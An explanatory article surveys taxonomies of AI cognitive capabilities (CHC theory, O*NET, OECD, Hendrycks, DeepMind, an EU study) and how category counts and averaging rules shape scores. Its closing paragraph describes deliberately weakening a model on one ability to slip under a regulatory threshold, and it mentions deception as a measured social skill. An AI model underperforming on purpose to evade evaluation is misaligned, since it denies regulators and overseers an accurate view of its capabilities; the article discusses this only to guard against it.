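# Classifying the cognitive capabilities of AI systems: the existing taxonomies and how many categories are useful

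## What a cognitive capability is and why evaluators classify them

A cognitive capability is something an AI system can do with information across many tasks, such as planning a sequence of steps, drawing a logical conclusion or working out what another person believes. Evaluators sort these capabilities into taxonomies, which are lists of defined categories, often arranged from broad to narrow. Companies can use such a list to decide which work to give a system. Advisers to the European Union have proposed one for deciding which models count as "general-purpose" under the AI Act. Safety evaluators hope that measuring a system's level on each capability will help them foresee what it could do in untested situations. Published lists range from four categories to several dozen, and they divide largely the same abilities in different ways.

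### From a score to a capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that scores 85% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in subjects from chemistry to law. The score is some evidence of how well the system does on questions of that kind. But it doesn't show why the system failed the other 15%, so it is a poor guide to whether the system can handle a new task that differs much from the exam.

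Prunty and colleagues compare predicting an AI system's performance from its benchmark score to predicting the result of a high jump. Suppose an athlete has cleared 85% of her attempts, and tomorrow the bar will be at three metres. The percentage is nearly useless here, because it leaves out how high the earlier bars were. Someone who knows that she clears any bar up to two metres, and fails above that, can predict that she will fail. The two-metre figure measures her ability on the same scale as the bar. Benchmarks rarely provide an equivalent, since their makers seldom record which abilities each question requires or how much of each. Prunty and colleagues concede that the real problem is harder than the high jump. A bar's height can be measured with a tape, but a question about contract law may require reading, memory and reasoning all at once.

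A task is a kind of job, such as continuing a number sequence, and an item is one instance of it, such as finding the number that follows 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. Performance is how the system did on the items under the test conditions, such as answering 85% of them correctly. A capability is an underlying factor that helps produce performance, and evaluators have to infer it. John Burden's *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) uses this distinction to separate testing that measures only performance from testing that uses results across varied tasks to estimate the hidden factors that produced them.

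*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes up a philosophical account by Harding and Sharadin, in which a system has a capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A system may fail a test item because of confusing wording or because it declined to answer, so one failure does not prove that the capability is missing. Success can also mislead, because the system may have memorised the answers if the test questions were in its training data.

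Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the idea a mathematical form, borrowed from the theory of educational testing. Write θ for the system's level of a capability, b for the difficulty of an item and a for how sharply success depends on the gap between them. Then

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

When level and difficulty are equal, the chance of success is 50%. With a = 1, a system two units above the difficulty succeeds about 88% of the time, and a system two units below it about 12%. As a grows, the curve approaches a step, as with the idealised athlete who never misses at two metres and never succeeds above it. A benchmark score is an average over items of varying difficulty, so a strong system on hard items and a weak system on easy ones can both score 85%.

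### Knowledge and propensity

Knowledge is the stock of facts and learned procedures that a system brings to a task. MMLU was designed to measure the knowledge a model picks up in its first stage of training, but later papers began to describe it as a measure of general intelligence. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) documents this change in language across several benchmarks. A score of 85% is encouraging if the new task needs facts of the kind the exam covers, but it is much weaker evidence if the system has to work out something unfamiliar.

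Researchers disagree about whether a list of capabilities should include knowledge. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that tests of generality should ignore acquired knowledge and measure how well a system gains new skills. Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), includes knowledge of the world under memory. Excluding knowledge suits a test of general intelligence, but someone forecasting how well a system will do ordinary work needs to consider what it knows.

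A propensity is what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the term in almost those words and provides scales for 28 propensities, including risk aversion, cooperativeness and need for power. In the formula above, more of a capability never lowers the chance of success, but too much or too little of a propensity can do harm. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 option is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A reckless system chooses the $500 option and an over-cautious one takes the certain $10, so only a system within a band of moderate risk aversion chooses well. Their model multiplies two curves of the kind shown above, one rising at the lower edge of the band and the other falling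 at the upper edge. As the upper edge goes to infinity, the model reduces to the capability formula.

Propensities can also distort the 85%. Guessing when unsure raises a system's score on a multiple-choice exam but harms its performance on a new task where a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that capabilities and propensities together predicted results better than either did alone. For instance, the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge helped to predict results on benchmarks where half the questions cannot be answered from the accompanying passage. They also describe a system that can assign staff to tasks well but favours one age group or gender. A test of its planning would not reveal this bias if it left out age and gender. A list of capabilities, however well divided, therefore covers only part of what a safety assessor needs to know.

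### What a system achieves and how it does so

Most taxonomies of AI capabilities describe results without specifying the mechanism that produces them. Burnell and colleagues do this explicitly, citing David Marr, the vision scientist who separated what a system computes from how it does so. On their approach, a high level of "reasoning" means that the system solves the problems people solve by reasoning, though it may not solve them the way people do.

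Readers easily infer human-like mechanisms from human-level results, an error that *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) calls the "ascription fallacy". The paper criticises the case made for Centaur, a language model that its makers trained further on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments and proposed as a candidate for a unified model of human cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues gave other language models, which had no such training, only information about the structure of one standard decision experiment. Those models matched the human choices about as well as Centaur did, and in some comparisons the difference was not statistically significant. Quite different systems can therefore closely match human behaviour.

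A taxonomy can reasonably leave the mechanism open, since interpretability research (the study of a model's internal workings) has so far explained mostly narrow behaviours. But a model may do well on a test of reasoning about other minds by matching the questions to similar ones in its training data, and Prunty and colleagues warn that such success may not carry over to unfamiliar situations. An evaluator who does not know how a system gets its answers therefore has to test each category with several kinds of task and with questions that the system cannot have seen.

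### The human theory behind many AI lists

Many AI taxonomies draw on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities, sometimes through an intermediate list. The theory has three levels, with one general factor, *g*, at the top. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Union, counts 10 broad abilities below it and more than 70 narrow ones at the bottom. The broad abilities include fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems), crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge), short-term memory, long-term storage and retrieval, visual processing and processing speed.

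Psychologists derived this structure from test scores using factor analysis. They give many people many different tests and calculate how strongly the scores on each pair of tests correlate. When scores on a group of tests correlate, they posit a latent factor, an unobserved variable that would explain the correlation. These narrow factors also correlate with one another, so a second round of analysis yields the broad abilities, and a third yields *g*. The psychologist John Carroll applied this method to more than 460 datasets and published the results in 1993. Raymond Cattell and John Horn had already arrived at a similar set of broad abilities, starting from the division between fluid and crystallised intelligence.

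The joint name came later. McGrew, who worked with both Horn and Carroll, recounts in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (2023) that the test author Richard Woodcock brokered it in 1999 because two test batteries in development needed a common vocabulary. Horn and Carroll both came to regret the impression that they agreed. Horn held that *g* was a statistical abstraction and not a real ability, while Carroll thought it might reflect something biological, though he later allowed that it could be a "mathematical artifact". McGrew now recommends speaking of CHC theories, in the plural.

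Critics have also called CHC theory circular, because the developers of the Woodcock-Johnson intelligence tests used it to design their tests and then used the scores to confirm it. McGrew replies that the charge is out of date, and points to an analysis of six test batteries and more than 3,900 people that supported the theory's classification of 65 of 66 tests. This is a partial answer at best, since by his own account CHC has guided the design of most major individually administered intelligence tests. Other critics object that the theory relies too heavily on factor analysis, which describes patterns in scores without explaining them, or that it neglects creativity and practical problem solving.

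After a century of testing people, psychologists still disagree by roughly a factor of two about how many broad abilities belong in the middle level of their taxonomy. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* uses about eight, with more than 80 narrow abilities beneath them. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* describes a version with 17 broad abilities, three of them unconfirmed, and reports that some leading experts would accept as many as 20.

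### Carrying the theory over to machines

A heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may display a number, but the robot has no pulse. Sühr and colleagues use this comparison to argue that scores on human tests do not carry their usual meaning when the test-taker is a language model. Test designers choose and calibrate their questions on a particular human population, and the interpretation of the scores depends on that calibration. Before comparing two groups, an evaluator needs what psychologists call measurement invariance. If X stands for the answers, ξ for the level of the trait and g for the group (not the general factor), the condition is

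F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ),

where F is the probability distribution of the answers. In words, two test-takers with the same level of the trait must be equally likely to give any particular answer, whichever group they belong to. Without evidence that this holds for people and language models, Sühr and colleagues conclude, nobody can read a model's score as a sign of the human trait.

Another difficulty is that psychologists derived CHC from factor analysis of human scores, which detects only abilities on which people differ. It can miss abilities that nearly all adults share but a machine may lack. Prunty and colleagues note that employers take a common foundation of perception, reasoning and communication for granted in human applicants. Employers cannot assume the same of AI systems, some of which have far more factual knowledge than any person but still have trouble perceiving and acting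 in cluttered visual surroundings. Burnell and colleagues expect that some human abilities will be irrelevant to machines and that machines will have some processes that humans do not.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, accepts that CHC is a theory of human cognition but still recommends starting from it. People will understand "reasoning" in its human sense whatever an evaluator intends, so starting with a definition that fits that sense is safer. On his account, a capability gets its meaning from its relations to particular tasks and to other capabilities, which evaluators can check against data. In people, for example, reasoning and working memory are correlated, but some studies have found language models that score very high on one and very low on the other. In such a case, Freiesleben would first suspect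 the benchmarks, but he allows that the theory may need changing for machines.

The objections are strongest against using human tests and norms. Borrowing the category names is less risky, as long as evaluators treat the list as a hypothesis about machines.

### Too few categories and too many

With too few categories, systems with very different weaknesses can get the same score. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU has 1,763 law questions and only 303 in chemistry. Over those two subjects, a system that correctly answers 92% of the law questions and 44% of the chemistry questions averages 85%, the same as a system that correctly answers 85% of each. Anyone who wants to know whether a model could help with a chemical process needs to see the chemistry score separately.

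But each extra category needs test items that isolate it, and these are often missing. Burnell and colleagues use only ten categories, yet they find large gaps in the available benchmarks for metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking), attention, learning and social cognition. Burden and colleagues began with 14 categories and recommended testing four, partly to reduce the work for developers.

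A finer division can also separate things that are not separate in the systems under test. Some splits are based on evidence. For example, psychologists divided CHC's long-term retrieval into learning efficiency and retrieval fluency after data suggested that the two were distinct. By contrast, Romero and colleagues list the need for achievement and the value of achievement as two propensities because researchers distinguish them in people, but acknowledge that nobody has shown that the distinction holds for artificial agents. If it does not, an evaluator who scores both will report one tendency twice.

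## The existing taxonomies and how to count their categories

The oldest of the main lists comes from the American psychologist Edwin Fleishman, who studied which abilities people need for different tasks. The US Department of Labor built his list of 52 abilities into O\*NET, its public database of occupations. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo assembled a list of 14 abilities meant to fit people, other animals and machines. Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2021) used it in *Measuring the Occupational Impact of AI* to estimate which jobs AI would affect. In 2025 the OECD published nine scales as its AI Capability Indicators. Also in 2025, *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, proposed ten domains in which a machine must match a well-educated adult to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI). Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026, by Burnell and colleagues,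 has a different set of ten top-level categories.

| List | Year | Where the categories come from | Number at each level | Left out, or without a category of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleishman's abilities in O\*NET | 1990s | Research on how people perform tasks and jobs | 4 groups, 15 subgroups, 52 abilities (21 of them cognitive) | Knowledge and social skills, which O\*NET rates in separate lists |
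| Hernández-Orallo's abilities, as used by Tolan and colleagues | 2021 | Psychology of humans and other animals; AI research | 14, with no lower level | Factual knowledge; bodily strength |
| OECD | 2025 | Psychology and AI research, with separate authors for each scale | 9 domains, each with several dimensions (6 for language, 7 for social interaction) | Hearing, attention, planning |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 2025 | CHC theory | 10 domains, with narrower abilities beneath | Movement, metacognition, social cognition |
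| Burnell and colleagues | 2026 | Psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science | 10 faculties, 45 headings, 90 further entries | Processing speed, creativity, propensities |

### Lists made for studying work

O\*NET rates how important each of the 52 abilities is to an occupation and what level of that ability the occupation needs. Everyday examples mark points on the level scale. For oral comprehension, understanding a television commercial is near the bottom and understanding a lecture on advanced physics is near the top.

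Of the 52 abilities, 31 are psychomotor, physical or sensory, such as arm-hand steadiness, stamina and night vision. The other 21 are cognitive and fall into seven subgroups: verbal, reasoning, quantitative, memory, perceptual, spatial and attentive. Someone assessing a language model would therefore start from the 21 cognitive abilities or their seven subgroups.

The 52 abilities in O\*NET do not include noticing how other people react and why, because O\*NET classifies this as a skill called "social perceptiveness". An evaluator who used only the abilities would have 21 cognitive categories and none for reasoning about other minds.

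Hernández-Orallo's list has 14 abilities: memory; sensorimotor interaction; visual processing; auditory processing; attention and search; planning and sequential decision-making; comprehension and expression; communication; emotion and self-control; navigation; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; quantitative and logical reasoning; mind modelling and social interaction; and metacognition.

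Tolan and colleagues used these abilities to link 59 generic work tasks, taken from surveys of workers and from occupational databases, to 328 AI benchmarks. Few benchmarks correspond directly to anything people do at work, so they connected each task to the abilities it requires, and each ability to the benchmarks that test it. This let them estimate a task's exposure to AI even if nobody had built an AI application for it. They found that some of the abilities attracting the most AI research, including visual and auditory processing, matter mainly to tasks that take up comparatively little working time in advanced economies.

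That finding concerns research effort, which is only a loose guide to capability. Many laboratories may work on a benchmark because no system does well on it. Mapping tasks and benchmarks to abilities also takes more work as the list of abilities grows. A full table of 59 tasks and 328 benchmarks against 14 abilities has 5,418 cells, and each added ability adds 387 more. Using O\*NET's 52 abilities would require more than 20,000 cells.

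Later authors have used both more and fewer than 14 categories. ADeLe, a method for rating how demanding test questions are, splits several of the abilities and adds kinds of knowledge, for a total of 18 scales. Researchers at Cambridge have a different list of 18 capabilities, while Burden and colleagues' study for the European Union recommends testing only four domains.

### The OECD's nine scales

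The OECD divides AI capabilities into nine domains to compare them with human skills in terms that education ministries can use. Three domains concern the physical world: vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence. The other six are language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, metacognition and critical thinking (one domain), and knowledge, learning and memory (also one domain). Each domain has a scale from 1 to 5, and the OECD describes the set as a beta version.

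Different specialists wrote the scales, and as a result the scales overlap. The language scale grades a system partly on its access to knowledge, its reasoning and its ability to learn, although knowledge and learning have their own scale and reasoning is central to the problem-solving scale. The social interaction scale includes parts of language, problem solving and physical embodiment. A system that reasons badly can therefore lose marks for it on the language, problem-solving and social interaction scales.

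The publisher presents the taxonomy as nine domains, but one of them, vision, contains a list of 32 component capabilities, such as detecting objects, locating them and analysing their motion. The other domains described here are divided much less finely. The researchers who worked on vision gathered judgements of how well AI performs on each capability and also rated 120 existing applications of computer vision. About half of the applications were at level 2, only three reached level 4 and none reached level 5.

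Rating a whole system on one of these scales compresses several dimensions into a single number. The social interaction scale has seven: embodiment, social memory, identity, communication, affective skills, perception and social problem solving. The OECD put both ChatGPT 4o and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, at level 2. ChatGPT had strong social memory but no body or sense of identity, whereas AIBO had a body and a basic identity but was worse at solving social problems. Anyone choosing between them for a particular job would need to compare them on the seven dimensions, because their level is the same.

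The same difficulty arose within a single system on the problem-solving scale. Language models could take in problems stated in everyday language, which belongs to level 3, but the kinds of problem they handled reliably were closer to level 1. The ratings, mostly of systems from the GPT-4 generation, are now long out of date, but newer systems can also have uneven strengths, which a single level will hide.

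### Ten domains as a definition of AGI

Hendrycks and colleagues took their categories from CHC theory, and Kevin McGrew, the CHC historian cited earlier, is a co-author. The ten domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Theory of mind (working out what others believe or want) is included under on-the-spot reasoning.

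Hendrycks and colleagues adapted tests from human psychometric batteries to score AI systems, and made each domain worth 10 points out of 100. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. These are still the only scores on the project's website, though both models are now far behind the best available. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience.

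With equal weights, the total depends on how finely the authors divided each ability. Memory has three of the ten domains, so it makes up 30% of the score. GPT-5 earned 4 points for working memory, none for storage and 4 for retrieval. If these three became one domain, scored at their average, and the resulting eight domains had equal weight, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to about 65% and GPT-4's from 27% to about 29%. The measured progress between the same two models would grow from 30 percentage points to 36.

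There is a decent argument for the finer division. If a system recalls facts from its training but forgets everything a user told it yesterday, three memory scores would reveal the defect, while a single score would partly conceal it. The finer division makes only the total score less meaningful, and a safety assessor seldom needs that.

Burnell and colleagues cite this paper among earlier efforts that they think cover too little of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. They try to fix both problems in their own list.

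### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues call their top-level categories faculties. Eight are basic:

- **Perception:** extracting and processing sensory information from the environment.
- **Generation:** producing outputs such as text, speech, movements and computer actions.
- **Attention:** focusing limited resources on what matters.
- **Learning:** acquiring new knowledge and skills.
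- **Memory:** storing and retrieving information over time.
- **Reasoning:** drawing valid conclusions and inferences.
- **Metacognition:** knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own cognitive processes.
- **Executive functions:** directing behaviour towards goals, for instance by planning or by suppressing a habitual response.

The other two faculties are composites that combine several basic ones. Problem solving involves representing the problem, retrieving relevant knowledge, breaking the problem into sub-goals, planning the steps and carrying them out. Social cognition involves interpreting social information and responding suitably. A low score on a composite faculty can therefore result from a weakness in a basic one. For example, a system might fail to solve a problem because it misread a diagram, and an evaluator who saw only the problem-solving score could not tell that this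 was the cause.

Carroll used factor analysis, whereas Burnell and colleagues drew instead on several kinds of research, including experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models. They could therefore include abilities that hardly vary among healthy adults, but no single procedure fixes the number of categories at ten. They present the list as a hypothesis about what a highly capable and general system needs, and as a starting point for revision.

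Some of the boundaries come with a test for telling two categories apart. For example, learning and memory are closely related but can fail separately. A system that recalls old facts perfectly but cannot update them has failed at learning, while one that takes in a new fact and later loses it has failed at memory. Generation covers how well a system produces an output, but not the decision about which output to produce.

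Other choices depart from human psychology to suit machines. Perception includes text as a separate modality, because language models receive text directly as coded fragments of words instead of seeing it on a page. People have no equivalent, so Burnell and colleagues propose that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. They also acknowledge that the list does not yet cover some abilities that machines have and people lack, such as generating images directly or perceiving with lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

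Burnell and colleagues also deliberately exclude processing speed and creativity from their ten faculties. Speed depends partly on hardware and network connections, so they would measure it alongside every faculty instead. They leave out creativity because judgements of quality are subjective, and they note that the list already contains some of its ingredients, such as the ability to switch between ways of thinking. The other two lists are nearly the same length but differ in content. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of their score, and the OECD gives creativity a whole scale.

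Burnell and colleagues propose building a capability profile by giving an AI system and a sample of people the same tasks, then reporting the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. The sample should represent adults with at least a high-school education or its equivalent. The tasks should be private, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. The profiles in the paper describe invented systems.

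Adding categories affects this method differently from an average. The threshold that interests Burnell and colleagues is beating the median person on all ten faculties. Splitting one faculty into three would add two more requirements, and a system that had passed on the combined score might fail on one of the parts. With Hendrycks and colleagues' average, merging or splitting domains can raise or lower the total.

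Tools also complicate the profile. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including any tools that come with it, because that is what people will use. But if a system can search the internet during a test of its memory for historical events, the test measures how well it searches. They propose to partly address this by giving the human participants the same tools, which makes the comparison fairer but still leaves memory unmeasured.

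They also acknowledge that nobody has yet shown what a weak score on each faculty means in practice. A system that plans badly will plausibly struggle with long tasks, but the size of the effect has to be measured, and whether ten categories are more useful than five depends on the result.

### Counting the appendix

The ten faculties take up about a page of the paper. A long appendix divides them into 45 numbered headings, such as deductive reasoning and theory of mind. One of the 45, "other modalities" of perception, is a placeholder for senses such as touch and smell. Some headings are divided into narrower abilities, 38 in all, and some of those are divided again into a total of 52 items, such as pitch detection and legal knowledge. Across all these levels, 110 entries are not divided any further.

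| Faculty | Numbered headings | Entries with nothing beneath them |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 5 | 30 |
| Generation | 4 | 12 |
| Attention | 3 | 5 |
| Learning | 6 | 6 |
| Memory | 5 | 19 |
| Reasoning | 5 | 5 |
| Metacognition | 3 | 10 |
| Executive functions | 6 | 6 |
| Problem solving | 5 | 11 |
| Social cognition | 3 | 6 |
| **Total** | **45** | **110** |

The same document therefore contains 10, 45 or 110 categories, depending on the level counted. At the finest level, perception has 30 entries, including the detection of edges and loudness, while reasoning has five. An evaluator who wrote one test for each of the 110 categories and averaged the results would give perception six times the weight of reasoning, which seems unsuitable for any safety assessment. The imbalance probably reflects how finely scientists have divided the senses rather than how much the senses matter.

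The 110 entries are also not all distinct. Grammatical correctness and word choice appear under both text generation and speech generation. Spatial, temporal and causal understanding appear as knowledge under memory and again as kinds of problem solving. Burnell and colleagues point out several borderline cases. Psychologists often class the control of attention as an executive function, and sometimes metacognitive control too. A system's knowledge of its own limits could count as knowledge about the world. Other authors could reasonably move these entries and arrive at eight or twelve faculties without disagreeing about the facts.

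The finest level includes some abilities that are relevant to safety work but not apparent from the names of the ten faculties. Social skills include cooperation and negotiation, but also deception and persuasion, which Burnell and colleagues note could each count as harmful depending on the context. A single score for social cognition would mix a system's ability to deceive with its ability to cooperate.

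### Where "15 to 50" comes from

*A Systematic Approach to AI Risk Analysis Through Cognitive Capabilities* says that taxonomies of cognitive capabilities typically have between 15 and 50 categories, but it gives this range in a parenthesis, without a source or examples. It is a forum post that grew out of a summer at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The author proposes taking a list of capabilities and a list of risks, and asking which risks each combination of capabilities could make possible. The author says the post took 30 to 60 minutes to write and asks for criticism.

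None of the five lists in the table above has a number of top-level categories within the range. O\*NET has four groups, the OECD nine domains, Hendrycks and colleagues ten, Burnell and colleagues ten and Hernández-Orallo 14. The European Union study's four are well below the range.

The claim holds more often one level down. O\*NET's 15 subgroups, its 21 cognitive abilities and DeepMind's 45 headings all fit within the range. The lists of 18 from ADeLe and from Cambridge fit as they stand. But O\*NET's full list of 52 is just above the range, and DeepMind's 110 finest entries are far above it. The version of CHC theory with 10 broad abilities and more than 70 narrow ones has no level within the range.

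So the figure is fairly accurate for the middle level of several hierarchies, but not for the lists that most evaluators would recognise by name. Anyone quoting a number of categories should say which level they counted.

### The competition for missing tests

DeepMind could not apply its framework immediately because about half of it lacked good tests. On 17 March 2026 it opened a competition on Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science contests, giving entrants a month to submit new benchmarks for five faculties: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues announced $200,000 in prizes, with two awards of $10,000 for each faculty and four grand prizes of $25,000.

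Turn Bench, a set of simple games, won a prize for executive functions. One of its two makers, writing as zxsimon, describes the work in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. The project started with metacognition, specifically whether a model can accurately estimate how likely it is to be right. Asking for a percentage seemed unreliable, because a model might report sensible percentages and then ignore them when it acts. zxsimon considered using bets instead. Suppose a correct answer wins $1, a wrong one loses $3 and declining to answer costs nothing. To maximise average winnings, a player should answer only if the chance p of being right satisfies p − 3(1 − p) > 0, which means p > 75%. Varying the stakes would reveal the confidence the model acts on, provided it acts to maximise its average winnings.

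The prize-winning games also judge a model by its choices. In the farm games, the player spends each turn either gathering resources or building a farm that will produce them later, and the goal changes partway through. In the battle games, the player has three creatures and must find out by trial which creature beats which opponent. There are eight variants, with 100 scenarios each. To save computing costs, the farm game awards a win as soon as the model makes the right change of plan, so the result depends mostly on that one decision.

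Five people who tried the games found them easy, but some leading models had difficulty with them. In one farm game, Claude Haiku had spent five days building a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then kept building. DeepMind's appendix lists noticing an error and acting on it as separate entries under metacognition, so this failure on a benchmark for executive functions belongs at least partly to another faculty.

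zxsimon is frank about the limits of Turn Bench. Nobody can be sure that a model is making its best effort, and a change of prompt may change the score. There is also no evidence that success in the games carries over to real work. A good evaluation, on this view, should either closely resemble the intended use or give stable results across many prompts and settings, and zxsimon says that Turn Bench does neither. Five testers are also far short of the representative sample that Burnell and colleagues asked for. And since each game calls on planning, flexibility and memory together, the benchmark yields a rough score for executive functions as a whole but cannot separate the six headings beneath it.

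Reports about the other winners give less detail. According to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, the results came out on 1 June, and one grand prize went to the company Eros GenAI for GAUGE, a benchmark of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. The article also relays complaints from Hacker News, a technology forum, that another grand-prize winner was AI-generated filler. It is an opinion piece that doesn't name or examine the entry, so the complaints are weak evidence about the quality of the tests.

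DeepMind returned to Kaggle in November 2026 with a set of 544 prompts and another hackathon, which *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026) presents as a test of language models' reliability. Reliability is closer to a property that an evaluator would want to know about all ten faculties, and is not itself one of them.

### One ability in several lists

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind and use it, as when someone adds 47 and 38 without paper. In CHC theory it belongs to short-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues make it one of their ten domains, worth a tenth of the total score.

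Burnell and colleagues place working memory among the executive functions, alongside planning and inhibitory control. They explain that it requires memory, attention and sometimes reasoning to work together, so it is not simply a kind of memory, despite its name. If someone gave equal weight to each of their ten faculties, and to each of the six headings within executive functions, working memory would count for one sixtieth of the total. A severe weakness in it that could lower a system's score by 10 points out of 100 under Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme would then lower it by less than two.

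The remaining lists cover it even less. The OECD puts immediate recall in the same domain as long-term storage, learning and knowledge. Hernández-Orallo has a single category for all memory processes. O\*NET has "memorization", the ability to remember things such as words, numbers and procedures, but no category for working with them mentally. ADeLe has no scale for memory of any kind.

A taxonomy of AI capabilities could reasonably leave out working memory. People differ in it because they can hold only a few items at once, whereas a language model receives the whole text of a task as input and can refer back to any part of it. Burnell and colleagues give a similar reason for not dividing memory into short-term and long-term. They write that those mechanisms belong to the human brain and may not be relevant to AI systems.

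But a model may not use the information available to it. In one of Turn Bench's battle games, Qwen3-30B discovered an ideal match-up on its third turn. It then kept retrying its other creatures and rediscovering what it had already found, although its input included the game's growing record. By the time it committed to the match-up, around the thirteenth turn, the rules had reversed and the match-up no longer worked. zxsimon attributes this to poor working memory combined with a lack of flexibility. This is a single game, and other explanations are possible, such as a habit of excessive checking. An evaluator whose list had no category for working memory would probably have recorded the behavior as a planning failure.

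## Cutting a list to fit the decision it serves

The OECD's nine scales grew out of a search for a single comprehensive taxonomy with a matching set of tests. In October 2020, the project's staff held a workshop with psychologists and computer scientists to find one. Psychology offered many candidates, but Elliott recounts in *Building an assessment of artificial intelligence capabilities* that the experts advised combining several approaches.

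One of their reasons was that human tests are designed for people, who have abilities, such as common sense, that a machine may lack. The experts also distinguished tests of single capabilities from tests of whole tasks. If a system fails at a task, the cause may be one weak ability or a failure to combine several adequate ones. An evaluator needs both kinds of test to tell which.

Elliott illustrates the advice with an example from language that combines a vocabulary test designed for people, pronoun puzzles designed for AI, a reading exercise from the OECD's school tests and a work sample of several hours in which technicians discuss how to build a device from drawings. No single taxonomy would have produced that set. The OECD wanted it because its main purpose was to advise on education, which requires a detailed picture of how people and machines might complement each other. A regulator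 deciding whether a law applies to a company needs only a yes-or-no answer.

### Four abilities for a legal definition

The EU AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. The Act defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". It doesn't specify how wide the range must be or how well the model must perform the tasks. The European Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, set up a pool of 15 outside experts to help with such questions, and Burden and colleagues proposed a test for whether a model meets the definition.

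They start with the 14 abilities compiled by Hernández-Orallo, who is one of the study's authors, and keep four:

- **Attention and search:** focusing on relevant information and finding items that meet given criteria.
- **Comprehension and compositional expression:** extracting meaning from language or other representations, and expressing ideas.
- **Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction:** generalising from examples, learning from instructions and accumulating knowledge.
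- **Quantitative and logical reasoning:** representing quantities and logical relations and drawing new conclusions from them.

Burden and colleagues chose these four as the most relevant to the legal definition. They left out sensorimotor interaction, for example, which matters a great deal to a robot but isn't needed for many of the demanding tasks a model can do. They describe the four as a minimum that any general-purpose model needs, and concede that "a different selection may be defensible".

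The study gives little justification for leaving out some of the other ten capabilities. It drops planning, metacognition and mind modelling without giving a separate reason for any of them. Burden and colleagues acknowledge that the legal definition involves acting towards goals, but they expect the benchmark tasks to cover this. That may be enough to establish that a model is general-purpose. A safety assessor who wants to know whether a system could carry out a long project or mislead its overseers would need the missing three, and should not use the list of four just because it is short and comes from a study for the Commission.

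The other reason for the cut was to reduce the work for developers, and how much it saves depends on the type of work. Burden and colleagues recommend ADeLe, the method for rating how much of each ability a question requires. Once the questions are rated, a model needs to answer them only once to get a score on every rated ability, so dropping an ability saves little computing. Dropping an ability saves more when evaluators calibrate the scores against people, because Burden and colleagues suggest collecting human answers to hundreds of questions in each domain. Abilities such as navigation would also need different tests from those given to a language model.

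### From four scores to one answer

A regulator could average the four scores and compare the result with a threshold. For scores x₁ to xₙ, Burden and colleagues consider three averages:

- Arithmetic mean: (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n
- Geometric mean: (x₁ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)
- Harmonic mean: n / (1/x₁ + … + 1/xₙ)

Suppose a model scores 5, 5, 5 and 1. The arithmetic mean is 16/4 = 4. The geometric mean is the fourth root of 125, or about 3.3. The harmonic mean is 4/(0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 1) = 2.5. With a threshold of 3, the model counts as general-purpose on the arithmetic and geometric means but not on the harmonic mean. With a threshold of 3.5, it qualifies only on the arithmetic mean.

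Alternatively, the regulator could set a threshold for each domain and count the passes. At a threshold of 3, this model passes in three of the four domains, so it would qualify if the rule required three passes but not if it required all four.

Burden and colleagues suggest the geometric or harmonic mean for a regulator who wants to be more cautious about applying the label. But the label brings legal duties, so some developers would prefer to fail the test. Under the harmonic mean, or a rule requiring four passes, a developer could avoid the label by making an otherwise strong model bad at one of the four abilities. The arithmetic mean and the three-pass rule are harder to evade in this way. Burden and colleagues ask evaluators to guard against deliberate underperformance and warn that developers could exploit small differences near any threshold.

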